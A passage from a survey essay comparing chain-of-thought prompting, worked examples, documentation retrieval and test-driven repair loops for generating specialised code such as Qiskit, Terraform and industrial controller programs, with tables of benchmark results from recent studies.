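Sprague and colleagues (2024) provided general evidence for this argument in *To CoT or not to CoT?*. They pooled results from earlier papers and tested 14 models on 20 datasets. Chain-of-thought prompting gave large gains on mathematics and logic and much smaller ones elsewhere. On MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice exam questions, it made almost no difference unless the question or the model's response contained an equals sign. Even on symbolic problems, it did worse than a symbolic solver, a program that carries out formal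 steps exactly. Remembering where the `prometheus` block belongs is more like answering an exam question than doing algebra, and checking a file against a schema is a formal step that a program can do without error.

Later work has complicated the claim about facts. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, tested three models whose reasoning can be switched on and off, mostly on simple factual questions that need no working out. Reasoning raised pass@k for all three, and in some cases nearly doubled it. Part of the gain did not depend on what the reasoning contained. When the researchers replaced the reasoning of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, its accuracy on one set of questions still rose from 20.6% to 26.2%. Much of the rest came from related facts that the model wrote down before answering, but when the reasoning contained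 an invented fact, the final answer was more likely to be wrong.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, which tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the original passage. The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% without reasoning. Reasoning recovered 40–65% of the stored facts that the models could not recall directly. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that a plain instruction to think step by step raised the scores of GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model, by about one point on two sets of factual questions. The same instruction lowered the accuracy of three models on mathematics problems.

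So a wrong name in a program does not prove that the model never learned the right one, and the argument from missing knowledge is too strong in its simplest form. But Wikipedia is a favourable case, because developers probably prioritise it in training. Calderon and colleagues found that the best models stored obscure facts almost as often as popular ones but recalled them much less often, frequently by more than 25 points. The settings of a rarely used cloud resource are obscure facts too. If a function was released after training or belongs to a private library, the model has nothing to recall, so the argument from missing knowledge holds in full.

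### How retrieval and a repair loop work

Novo, Bastidas-Jossa and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Quantum Code Generation*, tested a fairly simple version of both methods on Qiskit HumanEval, the set of quantum programming tasks on which Campbell and colleagues tried chain-of-thought prompts. Their retrieval works in four steps:

1. Collect the Qiskit reference documentation, the release notes and the library's core source code.
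2. Cut the text into passages and convert each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, with a model that gives similar vectors to passages of similar meaning.
3. When a task arrives, convert it into a vector in the same way and find the four passages whose vectors are closest.
4. Put those passages in the prompt with the task, and let the model write the program.

The benefit of retrieval depends on what is retrieved and how much. Documentation alone gave no consistent gain. Adding the core source code improved results by 1 to 4 points, but adding the code of four related Qiskit projects made them worse, as did retrieving 10 or more passages instead of four. The search also relies on the wording of the request, so a request to run a circuit on a simulator may bring up passages about simulators and miss the note that IBM removed `execute`.

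The repair loop starts with the program the model wrote using the retrieved passages. The system runs the program against the task's tests and, if it fails, sends the error message or failed check back to the model, which writes a new version. The loop ends when a version passes or after a fixed number of repairs, from one to five in this study.

If a program begins with `from qiskit import execute`, Python stops with an error that it cannot import that name. The message shows that `execute` is gone, but not that `transpile` and `backend.run` have replaced it. A model that has seen some newer Qiskit code can probably correct the program, while one that hasn't may invent another name.

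### Retrieval and repair on Qiskit

Novo and colleagues compared general-purpose models with IBM's fine-tuned Granite. The figures are pass@1 on 151 tasks, and the two repair columns also include retrieval:

| Model | Zero-shot | Retrieval | One repair | Up to five repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite, fine-tuned | 46.5% | | | |
| GPT 5.2-codex | 60.3% | 64.2% | 70.2% | 80.1% |
| GPT 5.2 | 61.6% | 60.3% | 73.5% | 81.4% |
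| GPT 5 | 60.3% | 64.2% | 72.2% | 80.8% |
| o3 | 53.6% | 57.0% | 69.5% | 79.5% |
| GPT 4.1 | 47.0% | 51.7% | 64.9% | 74.2% |
| GPT 4o | 44.4% | 46.4% | 58.9% | 65.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.9% | 70.9% | 80.8% | 85.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.5% | 64.9% | 79.5% | 81.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.6% | 57.6% | 62.9% | 76.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.7% | 51.7% | 64.2% | 70.9% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 42.4% | 41.7% | 45.0% | 56.9% |
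| Gemini Pro 3 | 68.9% | 64.2% | 74.2% | 75.5% |
| Gemini Pro 2.5 | 54.3% | 54.3% | 60.6% | 65.6% |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 61.6% | 61.6% | 70.9% | 76.8% |
| Gemini Flash 2.5 | 45.1% | 49.1% | 55.7% | 66.2% |

Twelve of the 15 general models beat the fine-tuned one with zero-shot prompts. Novo and colleagues summarise the recent models as scoring 60–65% either zero-shot or with retrieval, though three of them scored close to 69% zero-shot.

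Retrieval has the weakest results in the table. It raised the scores of eight models, lowered five and left two unchanged, and no score changed by more than seven of the 151 tasks. The researchers tuned retrieval only on OpenAI models. Five of the six OpenAI models in the table gained from it, while the results for Claude and Gemini were mixed, so a set-up tuned for those models might have done better. If missing facts caused most failures, documentation should have helped more. Either the search often missed the right passage, or many failures had another cause.

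Novo and colleagues also changed how much reasoning OpenAI's models did before answering. This setting is the closest the study comes to a test of reasoning itself:

| Model | Medium effort | Low effort |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.0% | 50.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 46.4% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5-nano | 17.9% | 36.4% |
| o3 | 53.0% | 52.3% |
| o3-mini | 41.7% | 37.8% |
| o4-mini | 42.4% | 46.4% |

Four of the six did better with less reasoning, which fits the argument from missing knowledge, but the test is rough. The researchers lowered the verbosity setting at the same time, and the scores do not match those in the main comparison, where GPT-5 reached 60.3% zero-shot. GPT-4o, which has neither setting, scored 47.0% in this test and 44.4% in the main one, so differences of two or three points in either table mean little.

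Up to five rounds of repair raised every model's score with retrieval by 11 to 23 points, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 85.4%. With repair, the whole set took Claude Opus 4.6 about 23 minutes instead of 10, and Gemini Pro 3 about three and a half hours instead of one.

An engineer should expect less than this, because the feedback came from the same benchmark tests that decided the score. A failed check can reveal part of the answer. In the sample task that Novo and colleagues print, the test checks that the returned quantum circuit has three qubits. The loop also stops at the first version that passes, so it works partly like pass@6, and the extra tries raise the score even if the error messages don't help. None of the study's configurations retries without the error message, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from the feedback.

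An engineer without such tests can still run the program and see import errors with no extra effort. These errors would expose the call to `execute`, but not a Grover search with three repetitions instead of two.

### Schemas and policies in Terraform

Terraform allows a fairer test of the loop, because some of its checks are available to everyone who uses it. Jouini (2026), in *Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation*, put 186 requests for Amazon cloud resources through three stages:

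- `terraform validate` compares the file with the provider's schema.
- `terraform plan` resolves the references between resources and works out what Terraform would create.
- A policy check, specific to each task, tests whether the result matches a formal statement of the request.

The fullest comparison used seven strategies with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model:

| Strategy | Failed validate | Failed plan | Failed policy | Passed all three |
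|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot chain-of-thought | 144 | 7 | 9 | 26 (14.0%) |
| Static retrieval | 98 | 15 | 12 | 61 (32.8%) |
| Active retrieval, documentation server | 82 | 10 | 15 | 79 (42.5%) |
| Active retrieval, passage database | 66 | 14 | 21 | 85 (45.7%) |
| Optimised demonstrations, no retrieval | 78 | 6 | 18 | 84 (45.2%) |
| Optimised instructions, with retrieval | 57 | 11 | 19 | 99 (53.2%) |
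| Repair, up to three retries | 43 | 9 | 17 | 117 (62.9%) |

In static retrieval, a program fetches documentation once before the model starts. In active retrieval, the model requests documentation while it works, so it can look up resources it discovers it needs. The optimised strategies use programs that automatically improve a prompt by trying it on training tasks and studying the results. One program picks solved examples, and the other has a stronger model, GPT-5.4, read the errors and rewrite the instructions.

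With chain-of-thought alone, more than three-quarters of the files broke the provider's schema, which is the error to expect if the model lacks the necessary knowledge. Active retrieval cut that number by more than half. Adding the optimised instructions to active retrieval raised the score by 7.5 points, partly by supplying facts. One rule places Prometheus monitoring under `open_monitoring`, and another gives the permitted password length for a certain kind of database user.

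Jouini tested the differences with McNemar's test, which uses only the tasks on which two strategies disagree. If one strategy alone solves b tasks and the other alone solves c, the statistic is (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c). The optimised instructions solved 24 tasks that active retrieval missed and missed 10 that it solved, a significant gain (13²/34 ≈ 4.97, p = 0.026). The counts against the optimised demonstrations were 35 and 20 (14²/55 ≈ 3.56, p = 0.059). This lead is slightly larger, at 8 points, but it could more easily be chance because the two strategies disagreed on more tasks. Jouini treats it as only suggestive.

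Both optimised scores may be too high, because some of the rules and examples may have come from tasks that later counted towards the score. The optimisers learned from 124 training tasks, exactly two-thirds of the 186 benchmark tasks scored, so the training tasks probably came from the benchmark.

Repair helped most, and the gain came largely from checks that any user can run. GPT-4o rose from 70.4% with active retrieval to 84.4% with repair. Its validation failures fell from 27 to 8 and its planning failures from 19 to 7, while its policy failures rose from 9 to 14 because more files reached that stage. Repair still left Qwen with 69 failures, 27 of which involved settings that do not exist. Jouini points out that Terraform reports an unexpected argument without suggesting the right one, so a model that has not learned the schema can only guess again.

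Some of the missing facts were not in any documentation. When Jouini added the policy text to GPT-4o's prompt, 11 of its 14 remaining policy failures disappeared. Those policies required particular labels, such as "example" for a storage bucket, that the requests never mentioned.

*IaC Generation with LLMs* (Nekrasov, Fossati and colleagues, 2025) examined why the schema errors happen, using 458 Terraform tasks from IaC-Eval, the benchmark from which Jouini's tasks also come. GPT-4o's files produced 774 errors in the technical checks, and 94.5% of them were schema errors. Terraform had refused 326 arguments, of which only 17 had ever been valid and then withdrawn, according to the provider's change history from 2017 to 2025. The paper classes the other 309 as hallucinated, although its method would also count a real argument in the wrong block. In Qiskit, by contrast, the typical wrong call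 is one that used to work.

They then gave GPT-4o documentation in several forms. Plain retrieval added the five passages closest to the request. A second form used a graph that links each resource to its arguments, its nested blocks and an example, so that the prompt received all the required settings, including those that the request did not bring to mind. A third added the optional settings that best matched the request:

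| | No retrieval | Passages | Graph | Graph with optional settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technically valid | 37.2% | 70.2% | 80.3% | 84.2% |
| Of the valid files, share that met the request | 72.9% | 74.8% | 72.8% | 74.0% |
| Both | 27.1% | 52.5% | 58.4% | 62.4% |

A variant with descriptions written by a language model reached 62.6% overall, the best result. (The paper's abstract gives 75.3% as the technical success rate, but that number is this variant's score in the second row. Its technical rate was 83.2%.)

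Documentation more than doubled the share of valid files but barely changed the second row. In one task, the user asked for a serverless MSK cluster and GPT-4o produced an ordinary one. Both kinds exist and have valid settings, so looking up the schema does not expose the mistake. The retrieval results are also somewhat optimistic, because Nekrasov and colleagues collected documentation only for the 199 resource types in the benchmark. Amazon's provider has more than 1,000, and a search among all of them would return more irrelevant material.

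### Industrial controllers

Programmable logic controllers are the small computers that run factory equipment. Engineers often program them in Structured Text, a language with an international standard that each manufacturer extends in its own way. Public examples are scarce, and a program for Siemens equipment may not compile on another maker's platform. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *AutoPLC*, built a system for this setting with four stages:

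1. A model writes a plan in ordinary language. For control tasks, the plan lists the states of the machine and what moves it from one to the next.
2. A search finds the three most useful solved cases in a library, and the system puts them in the prompt.
3. The system selects functions from the manufacturer's documentation that suit the plan.
4. The model writes the code, the manufacturer's own compiler checks it, and the model repairs the errors in up to three rounds.

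AutoPLC uses Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On 151 functions from a Siemens library, the model's code compiled 15.2% of the time when it worked alone and 92.7% of the time inside AutoPLC. On 718 functions for CODESYS, another platform, the figures were 57.7% and 92.9%. The solved cases came from the same collections as the tasks. Yang and colleagues excluded any case whose name contained the task's name or vice versa, but they acknowledge that cases with similar logic may remain.

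A program that moves machinery must do more than compile. Yang and colleagues also ran tests on 71 tasks for which both AutoPLC and MapCoder, a general code-writing system with the same underlying model, had produced code that compiled. AutoPLC passed every test on 35 tasks and MapCoder on 34. So the maker's documentation and compiler helped many more programs compile, but there was no sign that AutoPLC's compiled programs were more likely to behave correctly than MapCoder's.

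*PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested the behaviour of generated programs by connecting them to simulated plants. In one example, a gripper must hold a part before a lift rises. A program that closes the gripper, waits a fixed time and then lifts does these steps in the right order, but it leaves the part behind if the gripper is slow. The benchmark has 100 tasks and runs each program under several conditions, 473 in all. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, with no tools or retries, succeeded in about 84% of the easy and medium cases and 24.5% of the hard ones, in which separate jobs share equipment. Of its hard motion-control cases that ran, 65% broke a safety rule.

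Kim and colleagues then adapted four published systems, including AutoPLC, to run on GPT-5.5. Combining their two groups of tasks by the number of cases gives these success rates:

| Method | Easy (106 cases) | Medium (197) | Hard (170) | All (473) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 alone | 80.2% | 80.2% | 27.1% | 61.1% |
| AutoPLC | 88.7% | 81.2% | 25.9% | 63.0% |
| LLM4PLC | 81.1% | 80.7% | 17.1% | 57.9% |
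| SemaPLC | 82.1% | 79.7% | 10.6% | 55.4% |
| Agents4PLC | 78.3% | 74.6% | 11.8% | 52.9% |

Only AutoPLC did better than the bare model overall, by nine cases, and all four systems did worse on the hard cases. These are adaptations with limited budgets, so the original systems might do better on the tasks they were built for. Retrieval can also add little here, because each prompt describes the devices, signals and timing in full. The model still has to work out how the parts must interact.

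The benchmark also shows how a check can fail when the model writes it. Agents4PLC has the model write formal properties and then verifies the code against them. In one task, the plant confirms that it has received a part only after the gripper lets go. The generated code waited for the confirmation before releasing the part, and the generated properties required the same order, so the code passed verification but the machine never finished the job. A compiler or a provider's schema comes from outside the model, so it isn't affected by the model's misunderstandings.

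### Prompting inside these systems

Defenders of prompting have a fair reply to most of these results: the systems are full of prompts. AutoPLC plans before it writes, which is chain-of-thought prompting in all but name, and its retrieved cases are few-shot examples that a search has chosen. Yang and colleagues removed each stage in turn, which shows how much the parts mattered:

| Version of AutoPLC | Siemens library, compiled | Siemens competition tasks, compiled | CODESYS library, compiled | 23 control tasks, formally verified |
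|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 92.7% | 91.1% | 92.9% | 78.3% |
| Without planning | 91.4% | 86.7% | 87.1% | 69.6% |
| Without solved cases | 60.3% | 73.3% | 85.1% | 43.5% |
| Without function search | 84.8% | 84.4% | 87.9% | 73.9% |
| Without compiler repair | 66.2% | 64.4% | 84.8% | 69.6% |

Removing the solved cases hurt about as much as removing the compiler, and it hurt more on the Siemens library and the verified tasks. The examples seem to matter most where the manufacturer's dialect is furthest from what the model saw in training. As expected, planning mattered less for compilation, because a plan concerns the program's logic, which a compiler does not check. On the verified tasks, removing the plan did as much harm as removing the repair loop, though the difference was two tasks in each case. Yang and colleagues also avoided pseudocode plans because the model sometimes copied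 pseudocode into the program. Structured chain-of-thought could cause the same problem in languages the model knows poorly.

*PennySynth* (Shao, Innan and colleagues, 2026) combines few-shot prompting with retrieval and testing. It writes code for PennyLane, a quantum programming library, and retrieves from a collection of 13,389 solved examples instead of reference pages. With up to two repairs, it raised the pass@5 of Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 25 to 28 points on three years of competition problems. The examples also carried some outdated names and function signatures into the new programs, a risk with any worked example from a library that changes.

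Jouini's study has the opposite gap. It tests a chain-of-thought prompt, which was its weakest strategy, but no plain zero-shot prompt, so the 14.0% result doesn't show whether the reasoning steps helped, hurt or made no difference. The result for demonstrations does favour prompting. A prompt with one easy solved example and no documentation matched active retrieval (p = 1.0), although half of that prompt's remaining failures were invented settings.

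The closest thing to a direct comparison of prompting and retrieval comes from the original tests of IaC-Eval, in which GPT-4 solved 19.36% of the tasks. Nekrasov and colleagues report that few-shot and chain-of-thought prompting brought limited improvement in those tests, while retrieval brought the most promising gains. To settle the question for newer models, a study would have to keep the documentation, examples and checks the same and vary only whether the model writes reasoning steps.

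## The case that trained reasoning makes these prompts unnecessary

It is getting hard to run a study on the strongest models that varies only whether the model writes reasoning steps, because users can no longer switch the reasoning off. OpenAI rejects requests that set GPT-6.2 Astra's reasoning effort to "none". According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, thinking is always on in seven Claude models, including Claude Fable 5.2.

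People who hold that trained reasoning has replaced prompting claim that a model trained to reason doesn't need to be told to reason in steps, because it already does. They also claim that a worked example can tie the model to a worse pattern than it would have found alone. The evidence supports the first claim much better than the second.

### How a model learns to reason unasked

With chain-of-thought prompting, the request produces the steps, and an ordinary model may go back to answering directly once the user removes the instruction. A reasoning model writes its working, called a trace, because its developer changed the weights to make it do so. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Anywhere in Code Generation*, describe the usual arrangement with a formula in which x is the request, s the trace and c the code:

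P(c, s | x) = P(s | x) × P(c | x, s)

The model first writes a trace suited to the request, then code suited to the request and the trace. The same formula fits a prompted model, but a prompt changes x, while training changes the probabilities for a given x.

Their own training procedure shows how this happens. It uses about 14,000 programming problems and a form of reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards for its own attempts:

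1. The model writes eight answers to one problem, each with its own trace.
2. A program removes the traces and runs the code. An answer that passes every test earns 1, and any other earns 0. (A tenth of the full reward depends on the format of the answer.)
3. The program subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
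4. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

If two of the eight answers pass, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each passing answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each failing one −0.58. Nobody writes or grades the reasoning steps. Training makes the reasoning that tends to come before working code more likely, and eventually the model reasons that way without being asked. Developers can also train a smaller model to imitate a stronger one's traces. One collection of DeepSeek-R1 traces has more than 730,000 samples.

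In *Does More Thinking Pay Off?*, Huang, Pang and colleagues (2026) split 104 reasoning traces from four open models into 3,943 segments and labelled the purpose of each. In code-writing tasks, 43.0% of the segments chose or planned an implementation, 34.3% checked one, and 17.1% restated or clarified the task. That covers most of what a chain-of-thought prompt is meant to elicit. In bug-fixing tasks, 46.1% of the segments located the fault and only 4.8% checked a result. The models had not been instructed to divide their effort this way. The labels are rough, since the two main annotators initially agreed on only 68.6% of segments.

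Jiang, Zhang and colleagues argue that trained reasoning has a gap when it comes only before the code, because the trace is usually just a plan and some problems come to light only while the model is writing the program. Their method lets the model stop and reason in the middle of a statement. Their work also favours training over prompting, since instructions in the prompt often failed to produce this behaviour and they trained the model to do it instead. They report better results than earlier reasoning methods on four sets of general programming problems.

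### What the trace adds

The cleanest comparison uses Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba with an official switch that turns its reasoning on and off without changing its weights. Huang and colleagues ran it both ways on 866 Python tasks, five times each. In the HumanEval Pro and MBPP Pro tasks, the model writes an easy function and a harder one that must call it. In the BugsInPy tasks, it patches a real bug from an open-source project, and the patch must pass the tests.

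| Task set | Tasks | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Runs with a significant gain | Median trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval Pro | 164 | 71.1% | 76.5% | 2 of 5 | 3,318 tokens |
| MBPP Pro | 374 | 68.1% | 69.5% | 0 of 5 | 2,221 tokens |
| BugsInPy | 328 | 3.5% | 7.9% | 4 of 5 | 3,469 tokens |

On MBPP Pro, the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from −0.8 to 3.6 points, so there may be no gain. On BugsInPy the success rate more than doubled, but that means about 26 bugs fixed instead of 11 or 12.

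The reasoning uses many tokens. For a task that asked for the two closest numbers in a list, the model wrote 7,430 tokens of reasoning before a 12-line solution of 103 tokens. Longer traces did not reliably mean better code. On MBPP Pro, two of the other reasoning models, one with 70 billion parameters, scored below Qwen3-32B with its reasoning off.

Huang and colleagues then shortened stored traces and had Qwen3-32B, with its reasoning off, write a program from what remained. Results with the first half of each trace did not differ significantly from those with the full trace for any of the four source models or three task sets. There may still be a small loss. On HumanEval Pro, Qwen3-32B's own traces gave 76.8% in full, 74.2% at half length and 72.0% at a quarter, while traces from another Alibaba model, QwQ-32B, gave 79.3%, 76.2% and 72.4%. A drop of three points on 164 tasks is about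 five tasks, which a paired test will often fail to detect. Shortening stored traces does not by itself reduce the reasoning a model has to generate, because the full trace must be written first.

The results suggest that much of a long trace does little for the final program, so asking for more steps would probably lengthen the trace without improving the code. But the study doesn't test this directly, because none of its settings includes a chain-of-thought prompt. With reasoning turned off, Qwen3-32B received only the plain task, and an instruction to reason might have recovered some of the five points it lost on HumanEval Pro.

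Long reasoning traces can also prevent a model from answering at all. *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang, 2026) tested seven open reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on six sets of coding tasks, with a limit of about 32,000 tokens for reasoning and code together. A model overflows when it reaches the limit while still reasoning and never writes its answer. Overflow was mostly rare on short functions, although NVIDIA's OpenReason-7B overflowed on 27.7% of them. Several pairings of model and task set had overflow rates above half. In 94% of overflows, the trace was repeating the same text in a loop. OpenAI warns that reasoning can use up the limit before any visible output, and suggests reserving at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output at first.

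When the models did finish, reasoning helped on hard algorithms. Qwen3-32B gained 25 points on LiveCodeBench and 30 on CodeContests, both collections of competition problems. Reasoning was not consistently better or worse on BigCodeBench, which requires calls to many libraries and is the closest of the six sets to specialised code. Jin and colleagues found a similar split for structured plans, which helped every model on algorithms and hurt most of them on library calls.

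### Prompts tested on reasoning models

When reasoning models were new, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Do Advanced Language Models Eliminate the Need for Prompt Engineering*, reran prompting methods built for older models on GPT-4o and on o1-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. These are some of the pass@1 scores on HumanEval, averaged over three runs:

| Method | GPT-4o | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
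| Zero-shot | 90.4% | 93.9% |
| Chain-of-thought | 91.5% | 94.1% |
| AgentCoder | 96.3% | 95.1% |
| AgentCoder without execution feedback | 87.8% | 89.6% |

For o1-mini, the difference between the first two rows is one more correct program out of 492. In AgentCoder, one agent writes the program, another designs tests, and a third runs them and returns the errors. Without that feedback, both models did worse than with a zero-shot prompt. Wang and colleagues conclude that the feedback matters and that the wording of prompts has little effect.

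For the chain-of-thought row, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o write the reasoning, then put it in o1-mini's prompt, because OpenAI's restrictions kept o1-mini from writing out a chain of thought. The row therefore shows that a reasoning model gains nothing from a weaker model's plan, but it doesn't test the effect of telling a reasoning model to think step by step.

One HumanEval problem supports the case for trained reasoning better than the averages do. It asks for the path through a grid of numbers whose sequence of values is lexicographically smallest. After ten reasoning steps, o1-mini solved it with dynamic programming, which builds the answer from smaller subproblems. GPT-4o tried to search the paths one by one and ran out of time, as it did again inside two of the more elaborate prompting systems.

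Wang and colleagues also found cases where these prompts made results worse. When asked to describe a Java function in a sentence, o1-mini scored 4.23 out of 5 with a plain request, 4.15 with four examples, 3.98 with chain-of-thought and 3.76 when prompted to criticise and correct its own answer. GPT-4o improved with all three methods. A language model gave these scores, and the loss from examples is small, so this is weak evidence that examples hurt a reasoning model's performance.

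The tests by Twist and colleagues are more direct because they added instructions to the prompts of models that were already reasoning. One of these, Plan-and-Solve, is a kind of chain-of-thought prompt that has the model devise a plan and then carry it out. It did not consistently raise accuracy or reduce overflow. Other instructions had large effects that varied from model to model. One that discouraged step-by-step reasoning and asked for a brief look at inputs, outputs, edge cases and design choices cut Qwen3-8B's overflow from 21.4% to 3.6% at similar accuracy. The same instruction lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy by 17 to 19 points, as did a request to be concise, though that model had rarely overflowed. Every added instruction made OpenReason-7B overflow more often.

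Forcing the model to stop, by inserting the marker that ends the trace once it reached a set length, worked more reliably. With a suitable length, NVIDIA's CodeReason-7B gained almost 20 points. Users who cannot control the model's decoding can change only the prompt or the developer's effort setting. These results are a better reason to drop old reasoning instructions than redundancy is, because an instruction that helps one model can badly hurt a larger model in the same family.

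The main evidence against this case concerns GPT-5, which is itself a reasoning model. *Chain-of-Thought vs. Few-Shot* (2026) tested it on 80 generated functions, with and without chain-of-thought and with and without examples, in every combination. Chain-of-thought significantly improved accuracy as scored by each of two evaluators, but it also lengthened the average response from 166.55 to 305.20 tokens and raised its cost. Examples improved accuracy by one evaluator's scores but not the other's. They lengthened the average prompt from 50.75 to 219.55 tokens but left the length and cost of the response about the same.

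That result contradicts the view that the instruction is redundant, and it is hard to reconcile with the Python tests by Jin and colleagues, in which GPT-5 gained little from written plans. But it came from a small test in which GPT-5 wrote both the tasks and the answers, so the tasks may be unlike those that engineers set. Evaluators may also favour answers that show their working, which would not affect the results of a test suite.

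### What the developers advise

The three largest American developers publish prompting guides that give similar advice on reasoning steps but differ on examples. Google has a general guide, *Prompt design strategies*, and one for reasoning models, *Thinking prompting guide*. OpenAI spreads its advice over several pages.

| Developer | Reasoning steps | Worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Describe the outcome; prescribe steps only if the exact path matters | Start without them, then add a few if that fails |
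| Anthropic | Prefer a general instruction to a hand-written plan | Use a few, also when the model reasons |
| Google | Start with general instructions; add explicit steps if the first try fails | Always include a few |

OpenAI has advised against step-by-step prompts since its early reasoning models. The Decoder's *Boomer prompts don't work with its new reasoning models, OpenAI says* reported its advice to avoid the phrase "think step by step" with the o-series, because training had already taught the models to do so. The order for examples in the table comes from an OpenAI help page that recommends trying a zero-shot prompt first, then a few-shot prompt, then fine-tuning.

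Anthropic recommends avoiding hand-written plans because Claude's reasoning "frequently exceeds what a human would prescribe". It keeps the classic chain-of-thought prompt as a fallback for when thinking is off. Some Claude models may refuse older templates that ask them to write out their reasoning. Anthropic recommends that examples give the problem, the method to apply and the expected answer, which is close to the few-shot chain-of-thought prompt of 2022 with the working shortened.

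Google goes furthest in recommending examples, suggesting that clear ones can replace the instructions. It also warns that too many may make the model fit its response too closely to them. Anthropic advises varying the examples so that Claude doesn't pick up accidental patterns. Both companies accept that examples constrain a model, and treat this as a reason to choose the examples well.

Some of the disagreement probably comes from the kind of task each company has in mind. Google mostly illustrates its advice with formatting tasks, such as turning a burger order into structured data, where an example helps. OpenAI's advice for reasoning models is about hard problems with many steps. The companies know their models better than anyone outside, but they offer this advice without test results, so a reader can't tell how much it affects accuracy.

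### Conventions that reasoning cannot work out

A defender of prompting can accept nearly all of this evidence and still object that it comes from tests of general programming. HumanEval, MBPP, BugsInPy and the competition problems are mostly in Python, the language models handle best, and a request for an ordinary Python function contains most of the information the model needs. The tests show that prompts add little in those conditions, but models handle specialised code less well, and requests for it leave out more of the information they need.

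The most useful result for this reply comes from Wang and colleagues themselves, who also tested translation between Java and Python. They measured the share of test cases that the translated code passed:

| Prompt | GPT-4o, Python to Java | o1-mini, Python to Java | o1-mini, Java to Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 0 | 0.085 | 0.943 |
| One example | 0.776 | 0.803 | 0.954 |
| Summary of the source code first | 0.660 | 0.099 | 0.943 |

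The models could write Java perfectly well. The tests expected a single function, and the models often wrapped it in a class. For a trivial function, the difference would look like this:

```java
// What the tests expected
static int add(int a, int b) { return a + b; }

// What the models often wrote
public class Main {
    static int add(int a, int b) { return a + b; }
}
```

The second version is sensible Java, since a function normally has to sit inside a class, and reasoning about addition would not reveal that the tests required the first. Wang and colleagues count summarising the Python code before translating it as a kind of chain-of-thought prompting, but doing this left o1-mini's score at 0.099. One example raised the score to 0.803. When translating from Java to Python, the model already used the expected format by default, and the example made almost no difference.

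Specialised code has many rules of this sort. OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* includes a sample prompt for a team that writes JavaScript for Internet Explorer 6 and separates words in variable names with underscores. The prompt's one worked example is `var first_name = "Anna";`. Without the prompt, a model that knows modern JavaScript well would normally write `const firstName`, so a stronger model would break the team's rules just as surely as a weak one. The vehicle programs that Nguyen and colleagues tested are similar, and there the solved examples helped even o4-mini, a reasoning model.

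Such a rule can also be stated in a plain sentence, such as "return one function without a class". Wang and colleagues didn't test this, but it might have worked as well as an example. Agents can also look for conventions themselves. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* advises developers to describe their project's conventions, and its sample prompt tells the model to reuse existing code in the repository. Anthropic offers an instruction to read the relevant files before answering. An agent that opens a few files in a well-kept repository is in effect collecting its own few-shot examples. For a new project, or for a machine whose rules appear only in a manual the agent cannot open, someone still has to put the example in the prompt.

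## Whether the prompts reduce invented libraries and functions

The three views lead to different predictions about invented libraries and functions. If reasoning steps and worked examples matter most, a model should invent less when it reasons through a call or sees it in a solved task. If the problem is that the model lacks a fact, reasoning should help little and retrieval a lot. If trained reasoning has replaced prompting, the newest models should rarely invent anything, whatever the prompt. Few experiments test these predictions directly, and the closest one used a model with only 1.3 billion parameters.

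### Chain-of-thought and retrieval on a small model

After labelling the hallucinations in 3,120 programs, Liu and colleagues tried three ways of preventing them with DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, an open code model. On HumanEval, they compared the plain prompt with a chain-of-thought prompt and with one that had the model explain the task in its own words before coding. On the Python part of CoderEval, 230 functions from real open-source projects, they compared the plain prompt with retrieval. Their search cut each project's own code into overlapping windows of 20 lines and put the windows most similar to the task in the prompt. They tested every program and checked a random sample by hand for hallucinations:

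| Task set | Prompt | Passed all tests | Programs with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Plain | 61.59% | 30 of 115 (26.09%) |
| HumanEval | Explain the task first | 54.27% | 16 of 115 (13.91%) |
| HumanEval | Chain-of-thought | 51.83% | 18 of 115 (15.65%) |
| CoderEval | Plain | 14.78% | 62 of 144 (43.06%) |
| CoderEval | Retrieval | 26.52% | 29 of 144 (20.14%) |

All three methods reduced hallucinations, but only retrieval also produced more working programs. With chain-of-thought, the model solved 85 of the 164 HumanEval tasks instead of 101. It gained 6 tasks but lost 22 that it had solved without the prompt, and in 21 of those 22 the original program had contained no hallucination. McNemar's test, which Jouini used on Terraform files, gives 15²/28 ≈ 8.04 (p ≈ 0.005), so the loss is unlikely to be due to chance. When prompted to explain the task first, the model lost 17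 tasks, and none of the original programs for those tasks had contained hallucinations.

Failing programs rose from 63 to 79 of the 164, while hallucinating programs fell from about 43 to about 26 if the hand-checked sample is typical. Nearly every hallucinating program fails, so failures without a hallucination must have grown from about 20 to more than 50. Liu and colleagues blame the model's small size, saying that a small model makes mistakes in its reasoning and each later step builds on them. That fits the 2022 results of Wei and colleagues, in which small models did worse with reasoning steps than without.

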